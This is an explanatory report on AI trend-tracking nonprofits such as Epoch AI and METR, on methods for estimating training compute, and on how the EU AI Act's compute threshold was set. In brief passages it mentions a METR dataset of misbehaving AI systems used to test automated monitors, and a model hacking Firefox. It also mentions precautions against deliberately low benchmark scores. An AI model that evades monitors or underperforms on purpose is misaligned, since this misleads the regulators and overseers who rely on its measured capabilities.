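# How Independent AI Trend-Tracking Organizations Shape Policy and AI Company Decisions

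## Who the trackers are and how their numbers come to be used

AI trend-tracking organizations, or trackers, are groups outside the AI companies that regularly publish data, measurements or forecasts about how fast AI is advancing. Two small American nonprofits produce many of the figures that governments and companies rely on. Epoch AI collects data on the computation used to develop each model, the data centers that supply it and other inputs to AI, and also scores the resulting models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests what AI systems can do when they work on their own at a computer.

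People want such figures because knowledge of how the most capable AI models are developed is concentrated in a few companies, chiefly Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, argued that most other people with a stake in AI development, including policymakers and journalists, get only a limited and delayed view of it.

### Compute, thresholds and benchmarks

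Training a model means adjusting billions of numerical settings, over and over, until its outputs improve. Each adjustment takes a great many additions and multiplications, and the total over the whole process is the model's training compute. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one such sum on numbers with a decimal point. The largest models take more than 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to get through that many; ten thousand such chips would need less than twelve days. (FLOP/s, with the slash, is the speed of a chip and a different quantity.)

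Legislators can set a compute threshold on this scale and attach duties to every model above it. The best known is in the European Union's AI Act, under which a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP is classed as posing "systemic risk" and falls under stricter duties, unless its developer shows otherwise. Because a threshold determines who has to comply, estimates of training compute have legal weight that most research statistics lack. Training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold covers more developers every year. Epoch AI makes no policy recommendations, but Sevilla said it might, for example, publish a count of the developers a threshold would affect and note that keeping the count low means raising the threshold.

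A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which models are scored. Epoch's FrontierMath, for example, consists of mathematics problems, and its hardest tier has 50 research-level problems. By January 2026, all models together had solved 17 of that tier's 48 private problems (Epoch AI, 2026). Once the best models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, their scores no longer distinguish them, and someone has to write harder tasks. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, two of the measures that matter most later in this report, are attempts to avoid this problem. The time horizon rates a model by how long a human would need for the tasks it can complete, and the index combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale.

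### Epoch AI and METR

Epoch began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who gathered figures on hundreds of machine-learning models. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, they thought the field relied on hype and needed evidence. Their 2022 paper on training compute, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, was successful enough that a team of seven founded an organization that April. In the launch announcement, Epoch said its purpose was to support AI strategy and improve forecasts of "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an effect on society as large as the Industrial Revolution's. It has since adopted the broader, more neutral aim of improving public understanding of where AI is heading.

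Epoch AI started small. Its *2022 impact report* lists 13 people, equal to nine full-time posts, and one grant of $1.96 million. Early in 2025 Epoch left Rethink Priorities, the charity that had housed it, and became an independent nonprofit. That year it raised $10.3 million, spent $5 million and employed 21 full-time staff. It also counted 107 notable mentions in the media and in reports, twice the number for 2024, and nearly a million people used its website. Epoch AI's *Funders* records a grant of $22.7 million in October 2026, more than double everything Epoch raised in 2025.

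The November 11 issue of its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), illustrates the range of its work. It reported that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter doubles every nine months, and that 72% of global AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. It also announced a record capability score for Anthropic's newest model and described an experiment in which a freely downloadable model broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

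METR started as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit. It announced in September 2023 that it would separate and took its present name that December, according to METR's *Updates*. Beth Barnes, who had worked on safety research at OpenAI, co-founded METR and runs it. In 2024 it had income of $13.6 million and expenses of $8.2 million, according to the tax filing in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Epoch's spending rose 70% to $5 million in 2025, which puts its 2024 spending at about $3 million, so METR spent nearly three times as much that year. METR also received a commitment of about $17 million in October 2024 through a philanthropic funding initiative, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

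The gap in staff numbers is smaller. *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a New York Times profile that Malaysia's The Star ran in April, reported that METR had 30 staff. By November, METR's website listed 25 technical and seven operations staff, plus leadership and policy staff. With Epoch's 21, the two organizations have fifty or sixty people in total, which is very few for the amount of policy and corporate planning that cites them.

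METR has published mixed evidence on how fast AI is moving. Its time horizon measure shows rapid growth, but in a randomized trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. In a follow-up, METR estimated that newer tools probably gave a real speedup of about 20%, but some developers declined to take part, or held back tasks, because they did not want to do that work without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February says that this made the trial's design unreliable and that the true speedup was probably larger than the raw data suggested. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's capability update for November, reports that the abilities relevant to automating AI research and development are also getting harder to measure.

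The two nonprofits differ in how they get their evidence, and this affects what each can publish. Epoch works mostly from outside the companies, using published figures, satellite images and building permits. METR depends on the companies for much of its material, including unreleased models, and has accepted confidentiality as part of the work. Sevilla wrote in 2025 that Epoch was also considering testing models before release, but worried that nondisclosure agreements would keep it from sharing what it learned.

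METR is also much more willing than Epoch to tell governments what to do. It has responded to several US government consultations, including one on the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal to require developers of large models to report to the government. It also developed an early version of the idea that a company should tie its safeguards to measured capabilities, which many AI developers have since built into their safety policies. Epoch would call this advocacy, or something close to it. METR is therefore only partly a neutral source of measurements, unlike Epoch, which is fully one.

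### The AI Index, the forecasters and the official testers

Stanford University's AI Index is a yearly compilation of data on AI, probably the one most familiar to many officials. Much of its material comes from other sources, including Epoch AI, which collaborated with the Index on a report about the cost of developing AI and has done commissioned analyses for it. Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at the Stanford institute behind the Index, told Epoch that his colleagues use Epoch's work extensively. So when a figure in the AI Index matches one from Epoch, the Index may have taken it from Epoch.

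Forecasters use such data to predict what comes next, and mostly do not measure compute or test AI models themselves. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, and builds mathematical models of when AI might automate its own development. Metaculus is a website where people assign probabilities to future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions from experts and practiced forecasters and studies how accurate those predictions are.

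Artificial Analysis tests models and often publishes its rankings within days of a release. It is a business, and its comparisons of quality, speed and price mainly help customers choose a product. Epoch also sells services, and in 2025 it completed 13 commissioned projects and consultations for clients that included investment firms. Unlike Artificial Analysis, though, Epoch is a charity and spends any profit on its public research.

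Unlike the independent trackers, the UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government. It employs its own researchers and tests the most advanced models, so its findings reach ministers directly. It still relies on the trackers for some of its work. In 2025 it paid Epoch for advice, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) mentions that the institute used a METR dataset of misbehaving AI systems to check how well automated monitors catch them.

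### Five ways to use a number

Saying that a tracker is "influential" can mean at least five things.

1. Somebody cites the number as background. A Federal Reserve note on AI competition and the International Energy Agency's report *Energy and AI*, both from 2025, refer to Epoch's work.
2. Somebody enters it as a parameter in a model of their own. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project took the recent rate of software progress from the Epoch Capabilities Index and fed it into his team's forecasting model.
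3. Somebody adopts the method behind it. Google DeepMind assesses its unreleased models with "Rosetta Stone", a technique for putting scores from different benchmarks on one scale, which its researchers developed with Epoch.
4. Somebody asks the author for advice. Chris Painter, METR's president, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026 on incidents with AI agents.
5. Somebody gives the producer access, so that it can assess things outsiders cannot see. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models for a risk assessment, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes.

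These are ordered roughly from the loosest contact to the closest, but closer contact doesn't necessarily mean more influence. A company can give METR access, read the findings and change nothing. Supplying a parameter for a forecast looks more modest, but its effect is much easier to trace, because anyone with the model can enter another value and see how the forecast changes. It is usually harder to tell whether a reader then acted on the forecast.

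### How to tell use from influence

A citation shows that officials had a source available, but not that it changed their decision. They might, for example, choose a threshold for political reasons and then look for a reference to support it. If the tracker's estimate had been different, they would have changed the footnote and kept the threshold.

Better evidence comes in a few forms. A drafting record, such as an early version of a law or a memo between negotiators, can show that decision-makers had the number before they decided. A participant can say what persuaded the people in the room. The strongest evidence is a decision that would have gone the other way with a different number, as when a company's safety policy requires new safeguards once a score passes a stated level. But drafting records are incomplete, participants have reasons to overstate the influence of sources they like,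 and the last kind of evidence holds only if the company would have followed its own rule.

Epoch's 107 mentions fall at the weak end of this scale, since a mention can be a newspaper article, which doesn't show that the numbers influenced a decision. The testimonials in the same review are more informative, though Epoch ran the survey and chose which answers to print. Luke Muehlhauser is a managing director at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI work and Epoch's main donor. He wrote that Epoch's reports were a frequent source of parameter values for an analysis of AI timelines, and that timelines are a key question for the foundation's grantmaking. This is a participant's account of which decisions the numbers informed and how, but it doesn't identify a grant that would have gone elsewhere if the numbers had been different.

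Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a German policy group, described a longer chain. He and his colleagues relied heavily on Epoch's database of computing clusters for a report on Germany's AI compute strategy, and the report informed conversations with senior German policymakers. The first two links are solid. What the policymakers did next is missing, and that is the link that matters for influence on policy. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind said that the Rosetta Stone method supports many kinds of decisions there, without naming one. (DeepMind had also commissioned the work, which makes its adoption less surprising.)

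The claims about METR are bolder and need more care. METR calls its time-horizon research "central to forecasts of when AI will have transformative impacts" on its fundraising page, *Why donate?*. This can be partly checked by looking at which forecasts use the research and how. The New York Times profile goes much further. It repeats the quip that METR's chart is holding up the global stock market, calls this perhaps only a slight exaggeration, and links the chart to hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on chips and data centers. But it quotes no investor who traded because of the chart and no executive who built a data center because of it. Companies that expected to profit from stronger models had good reason to build anyway. The profile is strong evidence that the chart gets attention, but almost no evidence that it influences decisions.

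The published record can overstate the trackers' influence by including citations that had no effect on a decision, but it can also understate it because some advice is never made public. Epoch AI lists the EU AI Office and the British science ministry among its clients, and Sevilla has said that consulting for governments on sensitive topics sometimes has to stay private, as do the details of upcoming regulation. An official may have changed a draft after one of those conversations without citing anyone.

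## How training compute is estimated, and how far off the estimates can be

AI companies often don't disclose how much compute they used to train their models, so anyone who wants to compare a model with a legal threshold may have to rely on an outside estimate, usually from Epoch AI. Its public database covers more than 3,700 models, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. When a developer states a figure, Epoch uses it. Otherwise, it mainly uses two methods, both of which OpenAI had applied in its 2018 analysis *AI and Compute*. One method estimates compute from the size of the model and its training data, and the other from the chips used and how long they ran. Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in July 2024, for anyone to use both methods.

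### From the size of the model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the numerical settings that training adjusts. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so this "forward pass" costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. In the "backward pass" that follows, the computer works out how the model's error depends on each layer's parameters and on that layer's inputs. Each of these two calculations costs about as much as the forward pass, which adds 4 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains this reasoning, which for language models leads to a simple formula:

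training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers together and then by six gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model, reports the same total. Epoch's table of *Compute-intensive models* includes the same calculation as a check on Meta's figure, but the match may not mean much, since Meta could have used the same formula.

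A count by the chipmaker NVIDIA is a better test. NVIDIA calculates that training this model on one sequence of text takes 2.17 × 10^16 operations. At 8,192 tokens per sequence, the whole training set takes 4.1 × 10^25 operations, 9% more than the estimate that uses the factor of 6. Most of the difference is probably the computation that relates the tokens in a passage to one another, which that factor leaves out.

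Llama 3.1 405B is an easy case because it uses every parameter for every token. A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count in the formula. If a company publishes only the total number of parameters, outsiders have to guess how many are active.

### From the chips

The second method needs four numbers:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × share of peak achieved

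Meta's model card, which appears in Microsoft Azure's *Meta-Llama-3.1-70B*, combines the number of chips and the training time into a single figure of 30.84 million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chip. Meta used up to 16,384 of these chips, and the run would take 78 days if it used that many throughout. NVIDIA gives the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. At that speed, the full run would have totaled 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

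Chips in large training runs never get near their peak speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Meta achieved 38% to 43% of the peak, depending on the stage of training. In the main configuration, which used all 16,384 chips, each chip performed about 400 trillion operations per second. At that speed, 30.84 million chip-hours come to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

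This estimate is about 17% higher than the one based on the model's size. Lost time could explain much of the gap. In one 54-day period, the run stopped 466 times. Faulty hardware caused most of the 419 unexpected stops. Meta reported only that more than 90% of the elapsed time went to useful training. Subtracting a full 10% lowers the estimate to 4.0 × 10^25. The chip-hours may also include some work after the main training run, which the model card doesn't list separately.

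Few companies publish the share of peak performance they achieve, and without it the range of estimates is wider. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the current documentation for its database, gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs, which would put Llama 3.1 405B anywhere from 3.3 to 5.5 × 10^25 operations. Epoch therefore prefers to count operations when it has the information. Having both methods is still useful because a developer that wanted to misstate its compute would have to make two sets of figures agree. *Collection of External Scientific Studies* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Commission's research centre, lists such agreement among the possible ways to verify what developers declare.

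### When a company discloses neither

Journalists or analysts sometimes find out some of the details a company hasn't published. OpenAI didn't publish the size, training data or hardware of GPT-4, its main model of 2023, so Epoch estimated the hardware and the length of the training run from secondhand reports.

If even that is missing, Epoch can estimate training compute from a model's benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute it knows. It then finds the compute at which the curve matches the score of the model in question. Using many benchmarks makes the estimate less dependent on any one of them. Epoch also checks how well the curves predict scores that it left out when fitting them, and it considers how many chips the developer is likely to have had.

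This method is reliable only if the undisclosed model turned compute into ability about as efficiently as the models it is compared with. If its developer had better data or algorithms, the estimate will be too high. For the leading models of 2024, Epoch tried to limit this error by comparing them only with models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. The estimates also can't be used to study how compute relates to benchmark scores, because Epoch derived them from that relationship. Epoch tells researchers in its documentation to leave them out of such studies.

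### What the margins mean for GPT-4

Epoch AI used to describe its compute figures as accurate within a factor of 2 for most models and within a factor of 5 for recent models with undisclosed details. It has since redefined its confidence labels as 90% intervals with wider margins, according to its *Changelog*. "Confident" now means within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31.

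Llama 3.1 405B is in the first group. MedBERT, a medical language model, is in the second because its developers reported one week of training on a single chip but left out the number format, which could change the estimate by a factor of four. Epoch's documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of the third group.

Epoch's central estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. With the old factor of 5, the range is about 4 × 10^24 to 10^26, which includes the European threshold of 10^25 and just reaches the 10^26 threshold in a 2023 American executive order. With the new factor of 31, the range is 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26, and its upper end is well above both thresholds.

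Rough odds can be calculated by assuming that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so that an estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. The new margin then implies a 64% chance that GPT-4 exceeded the European threshold and a 23% chance that it exceeded the American one. The old margin, if also treated as a 90% interval, gives 78% and about 6%. Either way, Epoch's estimate supports saying that GPT-4 was probably above 10^25, but not stating it as fact. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* explains that Epoch puts question marks on speculative entries in some of its charts, but the warning is easily lost when someone copies only the number.

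Errors of this size matter much less for trends. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, so an estimate off by a factor of 3 is off by less than ten months of growth, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel out over hundreds of models. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued on similar grounds that the exact method of counting is not critical, even though there is no standard method. That seems right for trends and for models far from a threshold, but for a model near a threshold, the choice of method can determine whether a law applies.

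### How fast training compute grows

In 2018, OpenAI's *AI and Compute* estimated that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months. Four years later, Epoch's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* used about ten times as much data and found a doubling time of around six months. Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows 11.5-fold a year and about 200,000-fold over five years, while compute that doubles every six months grows fourfold a year and about 1,000-fold over five years. Epoch concluded that many analyses based on OpenAI's paper had been biased toward rapid growth. Epoch's paper was still its most cited when its director wrote about the organization's work in 2025.

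The slower figure is widely used. Heim and Koessler used growth of about four times a year in 2024, and researchers at MIT used 4.1 times in a paper on algorithmic progress. Both took the rate from Epoch, so their use of it doesn't independently confirm the estimate.

Growth may have slowed since. Anson Ho, who has written several of Epoch AI's studies of the subject, remarked in Epoch's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Chip-factory capacity also limits growth. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, estimated that perhaps 15% of that capacity was then used for AI chips. That leaves room for fewer than three doublings before the industry has to build more factories, and Redwood expected the growth of compute to slow by around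 2029.

### The dispute over algorithmic progress

Developers also learn to reach a given level of ability with less training compute, a trend usually called "algorithmic progress." The faster this happens, the sooner a compute threshold stops being useful, because models below it will be able to do what only models above it could do before.

The best-known estimate is by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted equations to data on 230 language models, relating each model's accuracy at predicting text to its size, training data and date. They measured progress as the improvement that size and data couldn't explain. They found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, falling by a factor of roughly 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

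This method assumes that all developers have equally good software at any one time, which isn't true. Those with the best software may also have the most compute, and the equations can then attribute the effect of one to the other. Parker Whitfill raised this objection and argued that true progress could be much slower. Ho has called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

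In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. (One of them, Neil Thompson of MIT, had also worked on the 2024 paper.) They took a small modern language model, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same score. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the changes combined gave a gain of only 7.9 times. Even when the researchers included other people's estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the total was below 100 times.

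Gundlach and colleagues explain that some improvements save more compute in larger training runs. The main one is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the scale of 2023 training runs, they estimated a gain of 352 times from the transformer. They attributed another 3.7 times to a better balance between model size and training data, and 2.6 times to everything else. The combined gain is about 3,360 times, and the earlier estimate was 6.5 times as large.

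If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the model chosen as the starting point. In their example, a series of mixture-of-experts models is trained with increasing amounts of compute. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but they stay about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the growth rate relative to transformers is zero. The amount of compute matters too. For a developer working with only 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have brought just a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues credit to better hardware.

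Ho, replying to an earlier version of the paper, accepts much of this but doubts the extrapolation. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the conclusion about 2023 depends on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. The study also included no experiments on training data, which Ho thinks is the source of most of the gains. He points out that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came almost six years after GPT-2. At his own best guess of tenfold progress a year, it would be a million times more efficient, and the two models' designs don't look different enough to account for that.

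Beren Millidge had already argued for the importance of data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He compared Llama 2, which Meta trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, with Alibaba's later Qwen3, whose training data included huge amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He wrote that Llama 2 probably contains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, but that nobody measures this. Some of the apparent gain in efficiency therefore comes from training data that more closely matches what benchmarks test.

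Patel and Han (2026) tested this directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published recipe for building a model and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two. Newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If these gains were independent, they would multiply to a factor of about 44, but the measured joint gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. Gains also overlapped in the MIT experiments, which is a good reason to distrust totals calculated by multiplying separate improvements.

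Patel and Han also warn against concluding that recipes hardly matter. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, about a millionth of what large commercial models use, and many design changes are meant to keep much larger runs from breaking down. Careful data filtering, however, may help small models more than large ones.

| Source | Basis | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Statistics on 230 models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times |
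| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extended to the scale of 2023 | 2.1 times |
| Patel and Han | Recipes and datasets of 2019–2025, tested at small scale | 1.57 times |
| Ho's later judgment, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* | Published estimates, with an allowance for later stages of training | 10 times (80% range: 2 to 50) |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. Patel and Han left out artificial data and everything that happens after the main training run, while Ho's guess covers all training. Anyone who needs a rate for a forecast or a regulation still has to pick one, and the results differ widely. An ability that requires 10^25 FLOP today would, in three years, require about 2.6 × 10^24 at the lowest rate in the table, 4 × 10^23 at the rate from 2024, and 10^22 at Ho's best guess. The experiments are good evidence that the 2024 estimate overstated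 what small developers gain. The evidence is much weaker for the largest developers, because nobody has published a comparable experiment at their scale.

### What the count leaves out

The 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Meta then put the model through six rounds of post-training to make it follow instructions and solve problems. In these rounds, the model typically generated 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and Meta kept only the best. Generating the rejected answers also took compute, but the 15.6 trillion tokens in the formula don't include them.

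In 2024, Heim and Koessler thought it reasonable to leave out fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model. It usually took around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and the highest figure they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. But they also cited estimates that post-training improvements could help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, so a count of operations could already miss a large part of what made a model capable.

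Reinforcement learning has made the omission harder to defend. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training reinforces the ones that scored well. Developers now use it heavily to produce "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. To estimate how much compute this takes, an outsider would need to know how many attempts the model made and how long they were, and companies rarely publish either. According to Ho, there isn't enough public data on post-training compute to work out even its growth rate.

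When a model is trained on synthetic data, meaning material that another model wrote, an estimate can include or leave out the other model's compute. DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's ability and took about 3% as much compute to train. But DistilBERT could not have been made without BERT, so one could also argue for a figure of 103%. The EU AI Act's recitals partly reflect the broader view, since they include the generation of synthetic data in the total.

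Training compute excludes the compute spent when people use a model, which increasingly affects what the model can do. A reasoning model can often solve harder problems when given more time, with no change in its training compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though with a much higher running cost. In November 2026, Epoch reported that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity in general.

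Developers can also shift compute from running a model to training it. Patel and Han report that companies train some leading models on up to 100 times more data than would be most efficient for training alone, because this gives them a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Two equally capable models can therefore have very different training compute totals, depending on whether their developers used more compute before release or afterward.

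## How compute estimates entered European AI law

In the European Union, a model's training compute can determine how strictly the law treats it. The AI Act keeps its heaviest duties on model developers for systemic-risk models, and Article 51 gives two ways for a model to become one. It can have "high-impact capabilities," which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Or the European Commission, the EU's executive, can decide that the model is equivalent in its capabilities or impact, using criteria such as the number of users. Capability is hard to measure, so the article adds a presumption: a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise. (A provider, in the Act's terms, is the company that puts a model on the EU market under its own name, usually its developer.)

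### What happens above 10^25

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of systemic-risk models have further duties under Article 55, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in its current form. They must test the model, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from intruders. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

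A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. It can argue in the same notification that the model is an exception. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it will judge such arguments. The provider must supply the evidence, and the extra duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. Pointing to safeguards doesn't help, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to control.

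A more promising argument is that the model isn't among the most advanced. Under the Commission's reading, the standard for "high-impact capabilities" rises as the best models improve. A provider can submit benchmark scores, or forecast scores if the model is unfinished, and the Commission will also consider how far the training compute exceeds 10^25. A model that barely crosses the threshold therefore has a better chance of an exemption than one trained with ten times as much compute.

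The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a legal instrument for updating the details of a law without passing a new one. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example if algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient.

### How negotiators arrived at the figure

The EU's institutions settled on 10^25 in the last weeks of 2023. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes whether to regulate the developers of large models at all as one of the most contentious and heavily lobbied questions in the negotiations. On December 1, according to Stanford CRFM (2023), a research center that studies such models, the European Parliament wanted binding requirements and the Commission had proposed two tiers of rules. Spain, which was chairing the national governments' side of the talks, also wanted two tiers,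 while France, Germany and Italy preferred "mandatory self-regulation" with few requirements. A two-tier law needs a test to determine which models belong in the upper tier.

Epoch's data had reached the debate by October. *RCG Position Paper* (Bas, 2023), an international science-policy group's recommendations to the negotiators, proposed a starting threshold of 10^24 FLOP and cited Epoch data showing that only seven models exceeded it. Bas thought a lower threshold would be harder to enforce and would cover models that posed less risk. The same month, Google (2023) sent the negotiators a paper that rejected compute, the amount of training data and the number of users as criteria.

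The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note the Spanish presidency circulated on November 28, set the compute threshold at 10^26. Under the draft, a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU would also have been presumed to have a significant impact on the market. Neither the draft article nor the preceding explanation gives a source for either number. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), relaying a report by the news site Euractiv, shows that by December 7 the compute threshold had dropped to 10^25 and the number of business users had become one of several criteria for the Commission's own designations. Negotiators reached a political agreement on December 8.

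The threshold fell by a factor of ten in nine days, and these texts don't explain why. One likely reason is that 10^26 would have covered no model that existed. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that Epoch's database now has four models from 2023 or earlier above 10^25 FLOP, the largest at 5 × 10^25. To cover GPT-4, the law would have needed a threshold below the outside estimates of that model's compute. But this explanation is a reconstruction. Bas's paper shows that somebody offered Epoch's numbers to the negotiators, who then chose a threshold ten times as high as he had recommended, but no drafting record shows that those numbers affected the choice.

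Experts disagreed immediately about how much the threshold would cover. On December 9, the law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) called it too high, because as far as he knew only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and one or two other models exceeded it. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2024) expected it to cover more than the EU had planned for. He pointed out that many companies had already spent more than $10 million on a training run, and guessed that a recent model from the French company Mistral was over the threshold. Epoch's count of models above it roughly matched Hacker's estimate in 2023, but rose from four to 24 by the end of 2024, in line with Clark's expectation of wider coverage.

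### The Commission's citation and the expert studies

Epoch's role is better documented for the period after the Act became law. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, cites a 2024 Epoch study for its statement that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros. The citation helps to explain the rule to the public, and perhaps to reassure small companies that it won't affect them. The study came out the year after negotiators chose the 10^25 threshold, so it can't have influenced that choice, and no duty in the Act depends on the training cost.

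The Commission's in-house research body, the Joint Research Centre, gave Epoch a more substantial role. Between September 2024 and June 2025, it coordinated a pool of outside experts on how to classify models under the Act, and later published six of their studies. The Centre says this work informed the Commission's 2025 guidelines, which also acknowledge the experts' input.

Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, and Lennart Heim helped write the study on training compute. Heim had defended compute thresholds with Leonie Koessler the year before. Erben and colleagues recommend standard methods for measuring compute and propose requiring providers to notify the Commission when they commit resources to the main training run. They also want clearer guidance on how certain a provider must be that a model will cross the threshold. For undeclared runs, they discuss protecting whistleblowers and monitoring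 large computing clusters. They expect any fixed threshold to become outdated, so they propose adjusting it through regular reviews and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups.

*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) includes a proposal to identify high-impact capabilities from benchmark scores instead of compute. Marius Hobbhahn, who led the study, heads Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behavior. Models that do well on one general benchmark tend to do well on others, so one number can summarize most of the differences between them. Principal components analysis, a statistical technique, determines how much weight each benchmark gets in that number. The regulator then picks a reference model, whose score becomes the threshold. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmark scores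 in a similar way, but for research rather than for deciding who has to comply with a law.

Hobbhahn and colleagues' example benchmarks include GPQA-diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They recommend updating the method every six months, having an expert group oversee the choice of benchmarks, and taking precautions against companies that deliberately score low to avoid regulation. Choosing the reference model would still be the hardest decision, and a political one, because the statistics can only rank models. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that choice to the enforcement authority.

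### What the 2025 guidelines adopted

The Commission published its guidelines on July 18, 2025, two weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. They aren't binding, but they set out how the Commission will enforce the Act.

The Commission's guidelines follow several of the recommendations on compute. Providers should estimate a model's total compute before the main training run begins, and notify the Commission then if the estimate is above the threshold. Providers may count either chips or operations, the two approaches that Erben and colleagues describe. This is the best evidence that people from a tracker helped shape European rules, but it's hard to say how much difference they made. The Act's recitals already stated that developers allocate compute in advance and so can know early whether a model will cross the threshold. Both methods had also been in common use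 since 2018.

The Commission didn't adopt the proposed schedule of regular reviews or replace compute with benchmarks. But benchmark scores can help a provider contest a classification, and the Commission says it may use them in future to judge whether a model is general-purpose.

The guidelines add a lower threshold that isn't in the Act. The Act defines a general-purpose model only in words, as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission now generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. To choose this number, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight widely used models with around a billion parameters, the size that the Act's recitals associate with general-purpose models. The estimates range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

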